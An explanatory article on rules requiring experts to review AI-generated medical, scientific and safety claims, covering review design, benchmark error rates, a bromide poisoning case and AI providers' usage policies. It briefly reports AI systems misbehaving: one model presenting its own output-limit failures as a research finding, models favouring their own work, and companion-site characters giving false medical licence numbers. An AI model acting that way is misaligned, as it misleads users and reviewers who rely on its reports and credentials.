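# Expert review requirements for AI-generated medical, scientific and safety claims

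## What an expert review requirement is

An expert review requirement is a rule that a person who knows the subject must check certain AI-generated claims before they are released or used to make decisions. This check is called domain review. The claims are mostly medical, scientific or about safety. The rule may appear in a software company's terms of use, a hospital's procedures, a journal's instructions to authors or a statute. Strict versions block the text until a named person signs off on it, while looser ones only ask that someone look at it afterwards.

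Suppose that a hospital pharmacist asks an automated research assistant for a report on a common painkiller. The draft that comes back contains, among other things, these four passages:

1. a summary of the published trials, with what each one tested and found;
2. a new pooled estimate of how much the drug raises the risk of stomach bleeding, a figure that appears in none of the trials;
3. a recommended daily dose for one of the hospital's patients, by name;
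4. a statement that the process the hospital's supplier uses to store the drug in bulk is safe.

All four are written in the same confident tone. Nothing in the text shows that the third is more dangerous than the first or that the fourth belongs to a different profession.

An automated research assistant is an AI system that searches sources, analyses them and writes up findings with little step-by-step human direction. Researchers usually call these systems deep research agents, after the products that made them familiar. *Deep Research Agents* (2025), a survey of the field, lists OpenAI's, Google's and Perplexity's among the leading examples. In the set-up that *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) uses, the agent can only search the web, fetch a page or stop. A search returns a list of titles, addresses and snippets, and a fetch returns the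 text of one page. The agent keeps searching and fetching until it has a pool of documents, and then a language model writes a report from the question and those documents.

The same paper grades a report on whether the documents support its facts, whether it reconciles them with one another, and whether it completes the task. These tests are sensible, but each compares the report only with the documents or the question. The documents don't describe the patient unless somebody has included the medical record, so a dose can agree with every page the assistant fetched and still be wrong for someone whose kidneys are failing.

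### Report, conclusion and advice

The first passage of the painkiller draft is a report, in the narrow sense of a claim about what a source contains. "The largest trial found stomach bleeding in 2% of patients" is true if the trial's authors wrote that, and a careful reader can find out by opening the trial. (Whether the summary is fair, and whether it leaves out a trial that matters, is harder to tell.)

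A conclusion is a claim about the world that the writer draws from the sources and that none of them need contain. The pooled estimate is one. Statisticians get such a figure by meta-analysis, which combines the results of separate studies into a weighted average:

pooled estimate = Σ(Yᵢ × Wᵢ) / ΣWᵢ

Here Yᵢ is the effect measured in study i and Wᵢ is the study's weight, commonly 1 divided by the square of its standard error, so that more precise studies count for more. In two invented trials of the painkiller, the larger showed a 10% higher risk of bleeding, with a standard error of 0.10, and the smaller showed a 60% higher risk, with a standard error of 0.20. Analysts average the logarithms of the risk ratios, and the standard errors are on that scale. The weights are 100 and 25, and the pooled result is a 19% increase in risk.

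That calculation normally assumes that both trials measured the same underlying effect. An analyst who thinks the true effect differs between trials, perhaps because the patients in one were older, will use a random-effects method, and the simplest of these gives a 27% increase from the same two trials. Neither 19 nor 27 appears in either trial, so a reader can't check the figure by looking for it there. In *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) list the ability to answer questions that no single study addressed as one advantage of meta-analysis. They also warn that it can "mislead seriously" and that it requires many judgements.

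Software that has only looked up a conclusion can easily appear to have drawn it from the evidence. In *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?*, Jung writes that drawing a conclusion, the harder task, involves finding the evidence, discarding poor sources, reasoning across studies, weighing those that conflict, and preserving the uncertainty in the final wording. Jung and two colleagues at Princeton built a test of this ability around the conclusions of Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews, or structured surveys of the research on a health question. The AI agents searched for Cochrane's published answers even when instructed not to, so the researchers had to filter out those pages to measure anything but retrieval.

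Advice tells a particular person, or someone caring for that person, what to do. It needs everything a conclusion needs, plus facts about the individual, such as weight, other medicines, kidney function and what the patient is willing to put up with. Under Cochrane's handbook, review authors should interpret the evidence in a way that can inform decisions, but must not recommend how to use a treatment, since the recommendation may not suit the reader's setting or circumstances. A Cochrane team that may have spent months on the trials will therefore not give the advice that the assistant gave in passage three.

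A small software change can turn a tool that reports into one that advises. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Clinical Use Guide* (2025) gives the example of an AI scribe, a tool that listens to a consultation and writes the notes. If an update leads the scribe to add recommended tests or treatments to its summary, it becomes a medical device and is regulated as one.

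Passage four is harder to classify. "The storage process is safe" is a conclusion about one process in one building, though it is worded as a plain description. The assistant would have been reporting if it had written that the manufacturer's data sheet permits storage below a certain temperature. The supplier's warehouse manager will probably read the sentence as permission to carry on, which makes it advice in practice. A rule that sorts claims by their wording alone will miss this kind of sentence, which is among the more dangerous kinds.

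### The five parts of a requirement

Any review requirement, however informal, has to settle five things.

An expert review requirement needs a trigger, the feature of an output that makes review compulsory. In the painkiller draft, the obvious trigger is that passage three recommends a dose for an identifiable patient. AI providers' policies use different triggers, and a trigger can also depend on who will read the text or on what could go wrong if they believe it.

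An expert review requirement calls for a qualified reviewer, someone with the training or experience to judge the claim and a licence where the law requires one. Expertise in one field doesn't qualify a reviewer to judge claims in another, so the painkiller draft probably needs three reviewers: a physician or clinical pharmacist for the dose, a statistician for the pooled estimate, and someone who understands chemical storage for the last passage.

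Another part of an expert review requirement is the act of review, meaning what the reviewer must do. This might be reading the draft for anything odd, or opening every trial and rerunning the meta-analysis. A rule that doesn't specify the task leaves most of its workload and value undetermined.

The usual phrase for a person's part in an automated process is "human in the loop", which leaves unclear what the person must do. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, define such a human as an individual involved in a single, particular decision that an algorithm would otherwise make alone. They contrast this with a human "on the loop", who oversees the process as a whole, and with "off-the-loop" systems, which run with no human involvement or oversight. Their definition follows the way most regulators think, but they consider it misleading, partly because people affect these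 systems in many other ways. It also leaves out the person's purpose, which may be to correct errors, to answer for the outcome or just to slow the process down. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) sorts the arrangements by how much the person does, from trivial monitoring, through a single action at the end, to real back-and-forth with the system. A clerk who clicks "approve" on the painkiller report is a human in the loop, but expert review also requires the person to be competent in the field and to examine the claim.

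The fourth part is the release gate, which holds an output back until a named person approves, changes or rejects it. A gate makes prior review possible, meaning review that finishes before anyone can rely on the output. Without a gate, a rule can require only retrospective review, after the output has reached its reader or someone has acted on it. That may be good enough for a summary of trials, but a review of the dose may come after the patient has swallowed the tablets.

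The last part of the requirement is a sanction for skipping the review, without which compliance is in effect voluntary. The sanction can be a closed account, a reprimand from an employer, a rejected paper, a fine or the loss of a licence.

*Aiding and Abetting Unlicensed Practice* (Nebraska Board of Engineers and Architects, 2025) describes a case that doesn't involve AI but has all five parts of an expert review requirement. Someone submitted plans to a state agency for the renovation of a single-storey business building of about 6,000 square feet. The trigger was the building's size, because state law requires a licensed professional for business buildings of more than 3,000 square feet. The reviewer should have been an architect or engineer licensed in Nebraska, and the act of review should have been that person's direct supervision of the plans. The gate was the professional's seal,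 which the plans lacked. The fifth part was the board's power to punish, which came into play only because someone reported the case. The outcome was fairly mild. Since prior review had failed, the board let the owner hire a licensed architect, at the owner's expense, to review the project retrospectively, and dismissed the complaint once that was done.

### Who imposes requirements

Four kinds of organisation write these rules. AI providers, which build models or sell access to them, include review duties in their customer terms. Employers and research organisations set rules for their own people. For example, *Agentic AI in Research*, guidance from Harvard's Kempner Institute, tells researchers to build in points of review, treat an agent's output as a draft and remain answerable for what they publish. Publishers require authors to disclose substantial use of AI and hold them responsible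 for every word of the paper, regardless of who or what wrote it. Governments decide who may practise a profession and which products may be sold, and they can make review a legal requirement.

The hospital pharmacist could easily be subject to all four at once: the provider's terms, the hospital's procedures, a journal's rules if the pooled estimate is to be published, and the law on prescribing. The four may differ on who must check what.

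### What the idea borrows

None of this began with AI. Expert review of machine-written claims draws on three older institutions, which put their trust in rather different places.

Professional licensing applies the check to the person who does the work. A licence is permission from the state, or from a body the state recognises, to practise an occupation that is closed to everyone else. A medical graduate generally needs one before seeing patients, and has to pass examinations to get it. After that, nobody inspects each prescription. The public relies on the initial screening and on the threat that the doctor could lose the licence.

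Peer review relies on an examination of the work. A journal's editor sends a manuscript to researchers in the same field, who read it and report on its methods and findings, usually anonymously. The editor then accepts it, asks for changes or rejects it. The referees do not need a licence, and their names seldom appear on the paper. If the paper turns out to be wrong, the authors are responsible.

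An engineer's seal is a stamp, on paper or electronic, that carries the engineer's name and licence number. By putting it on a set of drawings, the engineer takes responsibility for them. NCEES's *Model Law* (2023), a template for state legislation from the council of US engineering and surveying boards, would bar county recorders from filing a land survey without a licensed surveyor's signature and seal. Licensees could lose their licence for sealing work that was neither their own nor done under their "responsible charge", which the template defines as direct control and personal supervision.

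Of the three, the seal is the closest model for a person who signs off an AI system's draft, and the most demanding. Engineers have long let unlicensed staff do the drawing, but their boards forbid "plan stamping", in which a professional gets involved only at the end of a project and seals the finished work. The Nebraska Board of Engineers and Architects expects the supervising professional to have authority over the work in progress as well as the final product, and to be able to answer questions about the decisions in it. *Responsible Charge* (2017), a position statement of the National Society of Professional Engineers, says that reviewing documents after somebody else has prepared them, with no part in the design, does not count as responsible charge.

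An automated research assistant normally hands over a finished draft. The pharmacist had no part in choosing the trials, did not see the ones the assistant left out, and may not be able to explain why the bleeding figure is 19% and not 27%. By the engineers' standard, the pharmacist's signature would be a rubber stamp. The standard for peer review is lower, since referees always see the work after it is done. Whoever drafts a review requirement for AI has to decide which standard the reviewer must meet.

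## Why AI conclusions are held back for expert review

People who want AI conclusions held back until an expert has reviewed them usually give some mix of five reasons: AI systems still make errors, readers can't tell which answers are wrong, some harms are permanent, somebody has to answer for the claim, and outsiders seldom find out when a private chat with an AI hurts someone. How much a reviewer should be required to do depends on which of these concerns the review is meant to address. A hospital worried about errors needs a pharmacist who reads the relevant trials, but a signature could be enough for one worried about blame.

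### Errors remain

Language models sometimes produce fluent, confident statements that are false, which researchers call hallucinations. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) is a test of how often models do this when they could have declined to answer. The questions are factual and cover six fields, one of which is health. (The first version of *AA-Omniscience* had 6,000 questions, which an AI system generated from academic and industry sources.) Artificial Analysis, the firm that runs the test, computes two figures:

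net score = percentage correct − percentage incorrect

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + declined)

For the second figure, a rate of 50% means that, of the questions the model failed to get right, it gave a wrong answer to half and a partial answer or no answer to the rest. It doesn't mean that half of all the model's answers are false.

Leading models differ enormously on this measure. In October 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% when Artificial Analysis tested it in September, down from 92% for the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The firm's figure for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, was 59%. (The October version of the test dropped questions that had become too easy, so results from before and after don't compare exactly.)

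A model can get the most questions right and still give more wrong answers than another model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right, the best result in October, but its net score was only 46, so it must have got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Leaving partial answers aside, about one in four of the answers Fable 5.1 gave was wrong, compared with about one in fourteen of Carbon's. Readers of a finished report see only the answers, so this is the error rate that matters to them.

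These numbers overstate the errors in an ordinary research report. The questions are deliberately hard, and the test measures what a model can recall, whereas an automated research assistant can look things up. Looking things up helps much less with judgement, though. The evidence for this comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tried to hand its own work to AI models. It gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results by the standard it applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of that standard on average, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a human had submitted it.

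In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then wrongly presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The data were genuine and the write-up described them correctly, so a reviewer who compared the text with the results would have found no error. Only someone who understood how such experiments work would have thought to check the limit.

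Newer models have improved unevenly. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models tested reached the employee standard on any task drawn from Epoch's work, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans, which suggests that a second model may be a poor substitute for an expert reviewer.

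Anthropic noticed similar weaknesses when teams of specialists worked on scientific problems with Claude Mythos 5.2. Its assessment, quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, was that the model was very capable at supporting literature review but cited papers of only shallow relevance and overestimated the novelty of its small variations on existing work.

Jennifer Kraschnewski, a physician at Penn State, co-authored a May 2026 study in which physicians judged about 76% of common language models' diagnoses to be accurate. She told the newsroom Spotlight PA, for *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, that the models' error rate is more than double that of an average physician, which would put the physician's below 12%. The study measured accuracy by doctors' opinions, and doctors can agree on a wrong diagnosis. Even so, an error rate of nearly one in four is far too high for a hospital to act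 on the models' diagnoses without checking them.

### Readers can't tell which answers are wrong

Holding AI conclusions back for review needs more justification than an error rate. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but nobody proposes holding them back, because people know roughly how far to trust them and find out the next day whether they were right. Someone reading a chatbot's health answer has neither advantage. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) argues that users may mistake polished language for reliability and skip verification when it matters most. A model can present outdated guidance in the same tone as settled knowledge, and a summary of many sources can hide disagreement among them.

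Kraschnewski trusts doctors with these tools but worries about patients using them, because physicians put an AI system's output through "the filter of their medical education" before it reaches anyone else. Patients lack that training, and she isn't convinced that they take in the disclaimers on chatbot sites.

A layperson can at least ask the question again and see whether the answer changes. On a test of data analysis from spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). On the remaining questions, more than a third of the total, at least one of the five attempts was wrong. Asking again would expose some of these errors, but most people ask only once, and repetition can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

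Experts have the greatest advantage over lay readers in judging conclusions and advice, which nobody can check just by opening the source. The argument for expert review also depends on experts noticing what lay readers miss, and they often don't.

### Some harms are permanent

The case for reviewing AI conclusions before release depends on how much of the harm from errors would be irreversible by the time a later review found them. If all of it could be repaired, a hospital could release an AI assistant's answers at once, have someone check them overnight, and then repair any harm they had caused.

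Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, d the detection rate (the share of those that a reviewer notices and corrects), H the harm from a wrong output, and r the fraction of that harm that a later correction can still repair. Per output, prior review prevents harm of e × d × H, and retrospective review repairs e × d × r × H. The difference is what the gate achieves:

gain from holding the output = e × d × (1 − r) × H

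When r is 1, the gain is zero, and the gate only causes delay.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI assistant recommends doses for 1,000 patients, that 5% of the doses are wrong, and that the reviewing pharmacist catches 60% of the errors. The pharmacist finds 30 errors whether the review happens before or after patients receive their doses. If it happens a day after, perhaps ten of those 30 patients can still avoid harm. Holding every dose until it is reviewed therefore protects 20 more patients, while the other 980 wait without benefit. Whether the delay is justified depends on how harmful the wrong doses are and how long patients must wait.

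Waiting for review can also do permanent harm. DeVerna and colleagues complain that AI platforms handle a question about chest pain like one about restaurant hours, and want health questions treated as a separate category with higher stakes. That seems right, but a rule that held every health answer for a doctor would also delay advice to call an ambulance. A sensible requirement has to let urgent referrals through immediately, even though they are medical advice about one person and a wrong one sends someone to hospital needlessly.

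### Someone must be answerable

When a clinician's advice harms a patient, malpractice law determines who is liable. DeVerna and colleagues point out that no equivalent covers chatbots. They contrast consumer products with the AI tools that hospitals buy, which enter a system that already has licensing, malpractice liability, device regulation and institutional review. That system is imperfect, but it gives injured patients a way to seek redress.

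A medical licence number is useful because it identifies a person who can lose the licence. AI characters can give a number even though they have no licence to lose. Soon after Pennsylvania sued a role-playing and companion website, Spotlight PA's reporters asked AI characters on five other such sites for their credentials, and every one gave a false Pennsylvania medical licence number. "Dr. Jenna", a ready-made character on the site Talkie, claimed five years in practice and gave the number 12345. Kindroid, which runs one of the sites, said its model produces plausible text to match the role, as it would invent a case citation, and can't consult the medical board's register. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which also have no licence, made no such claims under the same conditions.

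Providers' terms shift responsibility towards the reader. After the poisoning case described below, an OpenAI spokesperson referred reporters to terms under which its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*. Under the company's terms for its healthcare product, clinicians should verify the output and exercise independent professional judgement, according to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*. Unlike a pharmacist, a member of the public who asks because they lack the knowledge cannot do this.

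An expert's signature makes a named person accountable for the claim, which gives the reviewer a reason to be careful and the patient someone to complain to. It can also shift blame onto a reviewer who had no realistic chance of catching the error. Liability law can provide accountability without review. DeVerna and colleagues propose extending physicians' malpractice liability to chatbots that people use for medical guidance, which would make the chatbot's provider answerable for a wrong dose whether or not anyone had reviewed it. Accountability is therefore an argument for expert review mainly where the law doesn't already hold someone else liable.

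### Harm from private chats is hard to see

A 60-year-old man who had read about the bad effects of table salt (sodium chloride) wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. He then went to a Seattle hospital, convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He began to hallucinate and tried to escape, according to 404 Media's *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT*.

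The diagnosis was bromism, a now-rare syndrome caused by prolonged exposure to bromide. It took days of treatment before the patient was lucid enough to tell his physicians that he had used ChatGPT. They couldn't retrieve the conversation, and wrote in their 2025 case report that they could never be sure what ChatGPT had told him.

The press made much of this case, and Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) describes one newspaper's headline as sensationalising a less dramatic medical article. It is a single case, and Dolan (2025), in *His psychosis was a mystery—until doctors learned about ChatGPT's health advice*, calls this form of psychosis rare but reversible, so it is a poor example of permanent harm. It also doesn't establish what the chatbot did wrong. If ChatGPT listed bromide as a substitute for chloride in a chemical process, the statement may have been true, and the man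 treated it as dietary advice. If it recommended bromide as a seasoning, any pharmacist would have removed the sentence. Only the conversation could show which happened, and it is missing.

DeVerna and colleagues argue from this missing record that harm from chatbots is harder to detect than harm from older kinds of health guidance. A doctor's advice is recorded in the patient's chart, a harmful drug leads to adverse-event reports, and a misleading advertisement stays visible to regulators. As reports of drug reactions accumulate, they can reveal a pattern that no single clinician could have seen. Two things prevent this with chatbots. First, only the company that runs the model can see the exchange, and AI companies give researchers no way to collect such data. (If people run an open model on their own computers, not even a company sees it.) Second, users often have no idea that anything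 went wrong. Someone whom a chatbot wrongly reassures about a symptom may never connect the conversation with a late diagnosis months afterwards. They expect harm to be least visible among people who rarely see a doctor for follow-up.

This persuasively explains why nobody has good figures, but it can't show that the harm is large, because the argument would be the same whether hidden harm was common or very rare. The benefits are hidden too, since someone who saw a doctor in time because a chatbot told them to is no more likely to file a report than someone who was harmed.

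If harm never comes to light, nobody can learn from it afterwards. This supports prior review less directly than it first appears to, because keeping records is a remedy as well as checking answers beforehand. Most of what DeVerna and colleagues recommend involves keeping and examining records: a right for users to obtain their own health conversations, a system for reporting and investigating harmful exchanges, and access for independent researchers. They ask for prior vetting by experts only where social media platforms would spread AI-generated health content widely. They also concede that public health agencies could not feasibly check the millions of variants that AI systems might produce for different audiences.

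### The access argument against review

All five reasons compare an unreviewed AI answer with one that an expert has reviewed. But for many people, the only alternative to the chatbot is a search engine, a relative or nothing. A rule that requires them to wait for a qualified person leaves them without an answer.

In a March 2026 poll by the health research organisation KFF, cited by DeVerna and colleagues, about a third of US adults said they use AI tools for health information or advice. Among those who had used AI for health advice, 65% said a major reason was wanting a quick or immediate answer, and 36% said they felt more comfortable looking things up privately. DeVerna and colleagues want much more oversight but accept most of the case for these tools. Chatbots put medical jargon into plain language, explain it again when the first explanation fails, and do so at any hour without embarrassment.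 They may be the only affordable source of medical advice for people who face language barriers or have no access to care.

If Kraschnewski's 76% carried over to 100 people with symptoms and no doctor, a chatbot would give 76 of them a diagnosis that physicians would accept. A physician would do better, but that doesn't help people who can't see one. Models also match or beat physicians on some tests, and where they do, expert review is harder to justify even for patients who have a doctor.

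A wrong answer can be worse than none. Someone with an unexplained symptom may worry enough to go to a clinic, but may stay home if falsely reassured. The number of correct diagnoses doesn't measure this harm, or whether the model got the urgency right, which can matter more than the name of the disease.

The second reply is that a model's test score doesn't measure how well people do when they use the model. Researchers supply the case in a test, but a patient at home has to decide what to mention, understand the answer and act on it. To use invented numbers, suppose a model is right 90% of the time when it has the full story, 70% of patients tell it the full story, and 80% of those who get a right answer act on it properly. If the patients who leave something out all get wrong answers, only about half of patients end up doing the right thing. The bromide patient shows how a patient can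 end up with a bad answer. He asked how to eliminate chloride, and a doctor would surely have asked him why he wanted to.

AI gives the worst service to the people the access argument is about. DeVerna and colleagues cite research that found answers to health questions were substantially less accurate and less consistent in other languages than in English. They also worry that offering imperfect software to underserved communities will weaken the incentive to provide human care there.

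These replies give more reason to be wary of chatbots than to hold their answers back for expert review. Nobody could staff expert review of every health answer that a third of American adults might ask for, and people with no doctor would wait longest. DeVerna and colleagues suggest letting AI systems answer health questions only from sources that professional medical societies have vetted. Experts would then review the sources instead of the answers, which would be less work. This wouldn't catch a bad inference from a good source, but it wouldn't make users wait.

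The access argument is much weaker in a hospital. The patient in the painkiller example is already under care, and the delay lasts as long as the pharmacist takes to check the dose.

### What changes as models improve

The first reason is weakening quickly. When Artificial Analysis published its first results in November 2025, only four of 40 models gave more right answers than wrong ones, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 3 Pro, the leader, had a hallucination rate of 88%. A year later, Google's models had rates of 4% and 11% on a revised set of questions. Epoch has removed basic chart-making from its evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. The same will probably happen with other tasks.

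Readers may not get better at spotting the errors that remain. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a One Useful Thing article about the newest Claude model, reports that the model's remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors or hallucinations, which makes them harder to describe. A careful layperson can discover that a cited paper doesn't exist, but hardly any could discover that an experiment had the wrong output limit. Readers who have seen a system be right a hundred times in a row also have less reason to check the next answer, so each remaining error may be more likely to go unnoticed.

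Whether private chats become visible depends on whether companies keep records and let patients, doctors and researchers see them, not on how good the models are. Companies could start doing both with their current models.

They also don't make a fatal overdose reversible, so r in the formula above stays the same. But the gain from the gate also depends on e. If the share of wrong doses fell from 5% to 0.5%, holding the same 1,000 prescriptions would spare two patients instead of 20, with as much waiting as before. Sparing two patients in a thousand is still plenty of reason to wait when a dose could kill, but for a claim whose worst result is a rash, the gate would stop being worth the delay well before errors reached zero.

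Accountability doesn't depend on the error rate. Even if a model gives only one wrong answer in a million, a patient injured by that answer is no better off than if a worse model had caused the injury. Nobody is accountable for the injury unless a reviewer has signed off on the answer or the law makes the provider liable.

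## Which claims require review

AI companies' policies mostly require review when a claim is used to advise a particular person or make a decision about them. They mostly don't require it for other claims, including some that could do more damage. The two most detailed policies changed in November 2026. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since the 12th, has long lists of what does and doesn't need review. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since the 20th, are shorter and leave more to interpretation.

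These policies are conditions of using the companies' services. They bind the customer, who may be a hospital, a software developer or a person with a chatbot account. They don't control what the model writes, so it may output a drug dose that the customer isn't allowed to pass on without expert review.

### Anthropic's triggers and exclusions

Anthropic's requirements apply to any "High-risk AI Recommendation", its term for a recommendation in any of 11 areas, from lending to immigration. A qualified person must review the recommendation before it reaches someone who might rely on it as advice, or before anyone uses it to carry out a decision. The customer must also tell the person affected that AI helped produce it.

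The medical area, which includes mental health, covers diagnosing a condition, and recommending, starting, stopping or adjusting a treatment or medication, including the dose. It also covers interpreting an individual's symptoms or test results to triage, diagnose, warn of side effects or plan treatment.

Healthcare access is a separate area, where review is required for setting priority for triage or a waiting list, deciding who is eligible for a treatment or programme, and refusing or ending one. A system that ranks patients for hip surgery therefore needs a reviewer even if no patient reads its output. Insurance is another area, and includes decisions on coverage, medical necessity and prior authorisation (an insurer's approval of care in advance).

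The first exclusion is general information, such as how a condition or treatment works, as long as nobody applies it to the individual's circumstances. "Kidney disease makes this painkiller more dangerous" is information, while "your kidney results mean you should stop taking it" is advice. Both sentences may rest on the same trials, and a reader with kidney disease can infer the second from the first without help. The rule distinguishes them by who takes the last step of the reasoning, which isn't a good guide to how likely the reader is to act. But without the exclusion, every encyclopaedia entry on kidneys would need a doctor's approval.

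Wellness content, such as education on sleep, stress, nutrition or exercise, is also outside the requirements. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) exempted wellness "advice", so a personal diet plan was fairly clearly exempt then and is less clearly exempt now. A question about diet can still lead to serious harm, as it did for the man who poisoned himself with sodium bromide.

A third exclusion lets an AI system explain a diagnosis, decision or advice that a qualified person has already given. A patient with a cardiologist's letter can ask what atrial fibrillation is and why the cardiologist mentioned a blood thinner. In a chat, the patient may naturally go on to ask whether the dose is too high, but the answer to that is a new recommendation and needs review.

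The review requirement excludes internal drafting, research, summaries and analysis, unless the text is the final recommendation delivered. This is the exclusion that matters most for automated research assistants, because it covers nearly everything they write for professionals.

### Decisions in the person's favour

Anthropic waives human review for some decisions that wholly favour the person, where the law permits. The waiver applies to paying an insurance claim, approving coverage or prior authorisation for care a clinician has ordered, granting eligibility for a healthcare service or programme, and granting or continuing a public benefit. Partial approvals, reduced amounts and conditional approvals don't qualify.

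The likely reasoning is that a wrong refusal leaves a patient without treatment, whereas a wrong approval mostly costs money to the insurer, which chose the software. In a hypothetical example, an insurer's AI system handles 1,000 requests for prior authorisation and would approve 800 in full, approve 50 in part and refuse 150. Staff have to review the 200 partial approvals and refusals, and the other 800 patients get their answer at once. Holding the 800 full approvals for review would protect hardly any patients, because a clinician has already judged that each patient needs the care.

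That last condition is important, but it is missing from the item on healthcare programmes. A system could admit someone who should be in hospital to a home-monitoring programme, and the decision would look wholly favourable.

The waiver doesn't cover good news about someone's health. An "all clear" is a diagnosis, so it needs review as much as a finding of cancer does. This seems right, given how much harm false reassurance can do. The waiver doesn't cover waiting-list priority either, presumably because moving one patient up moves others down.

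### Business customers and people asking for themselves

In August 2025 Anthropic narrowed its requirements, or at least its account of them, to consumer-facing outputs. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) said that they did not apply to dealings between businesses. The present policy has no such limit and applies the requirements to anyone who uses the products to make a high-risk recommendation. In 2025, a company that sells dosing software to hospitals could have argued that its outputs passed from one business to another. Now the requirements apply if the dose is for a specific individual. Business operations that neither advise nor decide about an individual remain exempt.

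According to Search Engine Journal's *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers*, Anthropic said its requirements for high-risk recommendations hadn't changed and that it had rewritten the section to clarify which recommendations they cover. The September 2025 clause, which ConductAtlas' *High-Risk Use Case Operator Safeguard Requirements* preserves, partly supports this. It already covered recommendations "directly affecting individuals or consumers", and a hospital patient is an individual. But a software supplier that had relied on the August announcement would notice a difference.

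It is less clear whether the requirements cover people who ask on their own behalf. *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), a note by the law firm Marks & Clerk, points out that the policy binds individuals using Claude's apps as well as developers and companies. Suppose a man asks Claude how much of the painkiller he can take with his blood-pressure tablets. The answer recommends a dose he may rely on, and no qualified person has seen it. The better reading is that the requirements don't apply to him, because they cover users who "provide" a recommendation, and people don't provide recommendations to themselves. A literal reading might oblige him to have a pharmacist check the answer before he reads it, which is absurd. Anthropic could settle the point by adding another exclusion.

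### OpenAI's and Google's rules

OpenAI's policies bar customers from building or offering AI tools that give "others" tailored advice of a kind that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Because the rule covers only advice to others, a person may still ask about their own blood-pressure tablets. Customers also may not state or imply that the AI holds professional credentials. A chatbot character with a made-up medical licence number would clearly break this rule.

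To meet this test, advice must be both tailored and of a kind that requires a licence. Licensing depends on local law, so the same diet plan might need a professional's involvement in one US state but not in another. Anthropic's medical triggers don't vary in this way, because whether a claim involves a dose doesn't depend on local law.

OpenAI also bans automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review. The ban covers decisions, transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect a person's rights, safety or access to essential services. The sensitive areas include medicine, insurance and product safety components. The clause requires a human reviewer but doesn't specify any expertise.

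OpenAI's policy also makes no exception for favorable decisions. The 800 automatic approvals that Anthropic would allow could breach it, because access to treatment is a highly material interest. An insurer might reply that approving a request isn't a high-stakes action because the danger lies in refusing it, and the policy's wording supports either view.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) similarly bars users from letting the software make automated decisions in high-risk domains, including healthcare, without human supervision if those decisions have a "material detrimental impact on individual rights". The word "detrimental" has much of the same effect as Anthropic's exception. An earlier version, the *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, prohibited automated decisions in these domains, with no exception for human supervision. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations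 Prohibited Use Policy*, which covers a set of its health models, has the same unconditional wording.

Google's general policy has no rule about tailored advice. An app that recommended doses to patients with no professional involved would break the rule on automated decisions only if a recommendation counts as a decision, which is doubtful when the patient makes the final choice.

### From app review to licensed advice

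According to Packt's *Understanding use case guidelines*, OpenAI at first had to approve each application built on GPT-3, its 2020 language model, case by case before it went live. In March 2021 the company added detailed requirements for particular uses. This review controlled the release of applications, not of the answers they would later give. OpenAI's changelog shows that developers no longer had to wait for approval from October 2022, and no longer had to register their applications two weeks later. OpenAI would instead look for violations using automated and manual methods.

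Customers then became responsible for review. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) told businesses that gave consumers legal, medical or financial advice to have a qualified professional review any content before the consumer received it. The June 2024 policy applied more widely, to anything affecting healthcare decisions, diagnosis, patient care or medical guidance. Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) explained that such decisions can have significant consequences for individuals and require specialised expertise. But Anthropic now required review only of advice, recommendations and subjective decisions that directly affected individuals, and "strongly encouraged" it for everything else.

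A change to OpenAI's rule attracted far more attention. The older wording, as quoted in *API usage policy*, a developer's question on the company's forum, barred customers from providing tailored medical advice "without review by a qualified professional". The version of 29 October 2025 changed the condition to "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional".

Within days, news sites reported that ChatGPT would stop answering health questions. News Ghana's *OpenAI Restricts ChatGPT From Providing Professional Medical and Legal Advice* said the chatbot would no longer name medications or give dosages. The policy contained none of these restrictions. Storyboard18's *OpenAI debunks 'ban' on ChatGPT health and legal advice* traces the confusion to a widely shared post on X, which its author later deleted, and quotes Karan Singhal, OpenAI's head of health AI, as saying that the model's behaviour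 was unchanged. OpenAI also told CTV News that its terms hadn't changed.

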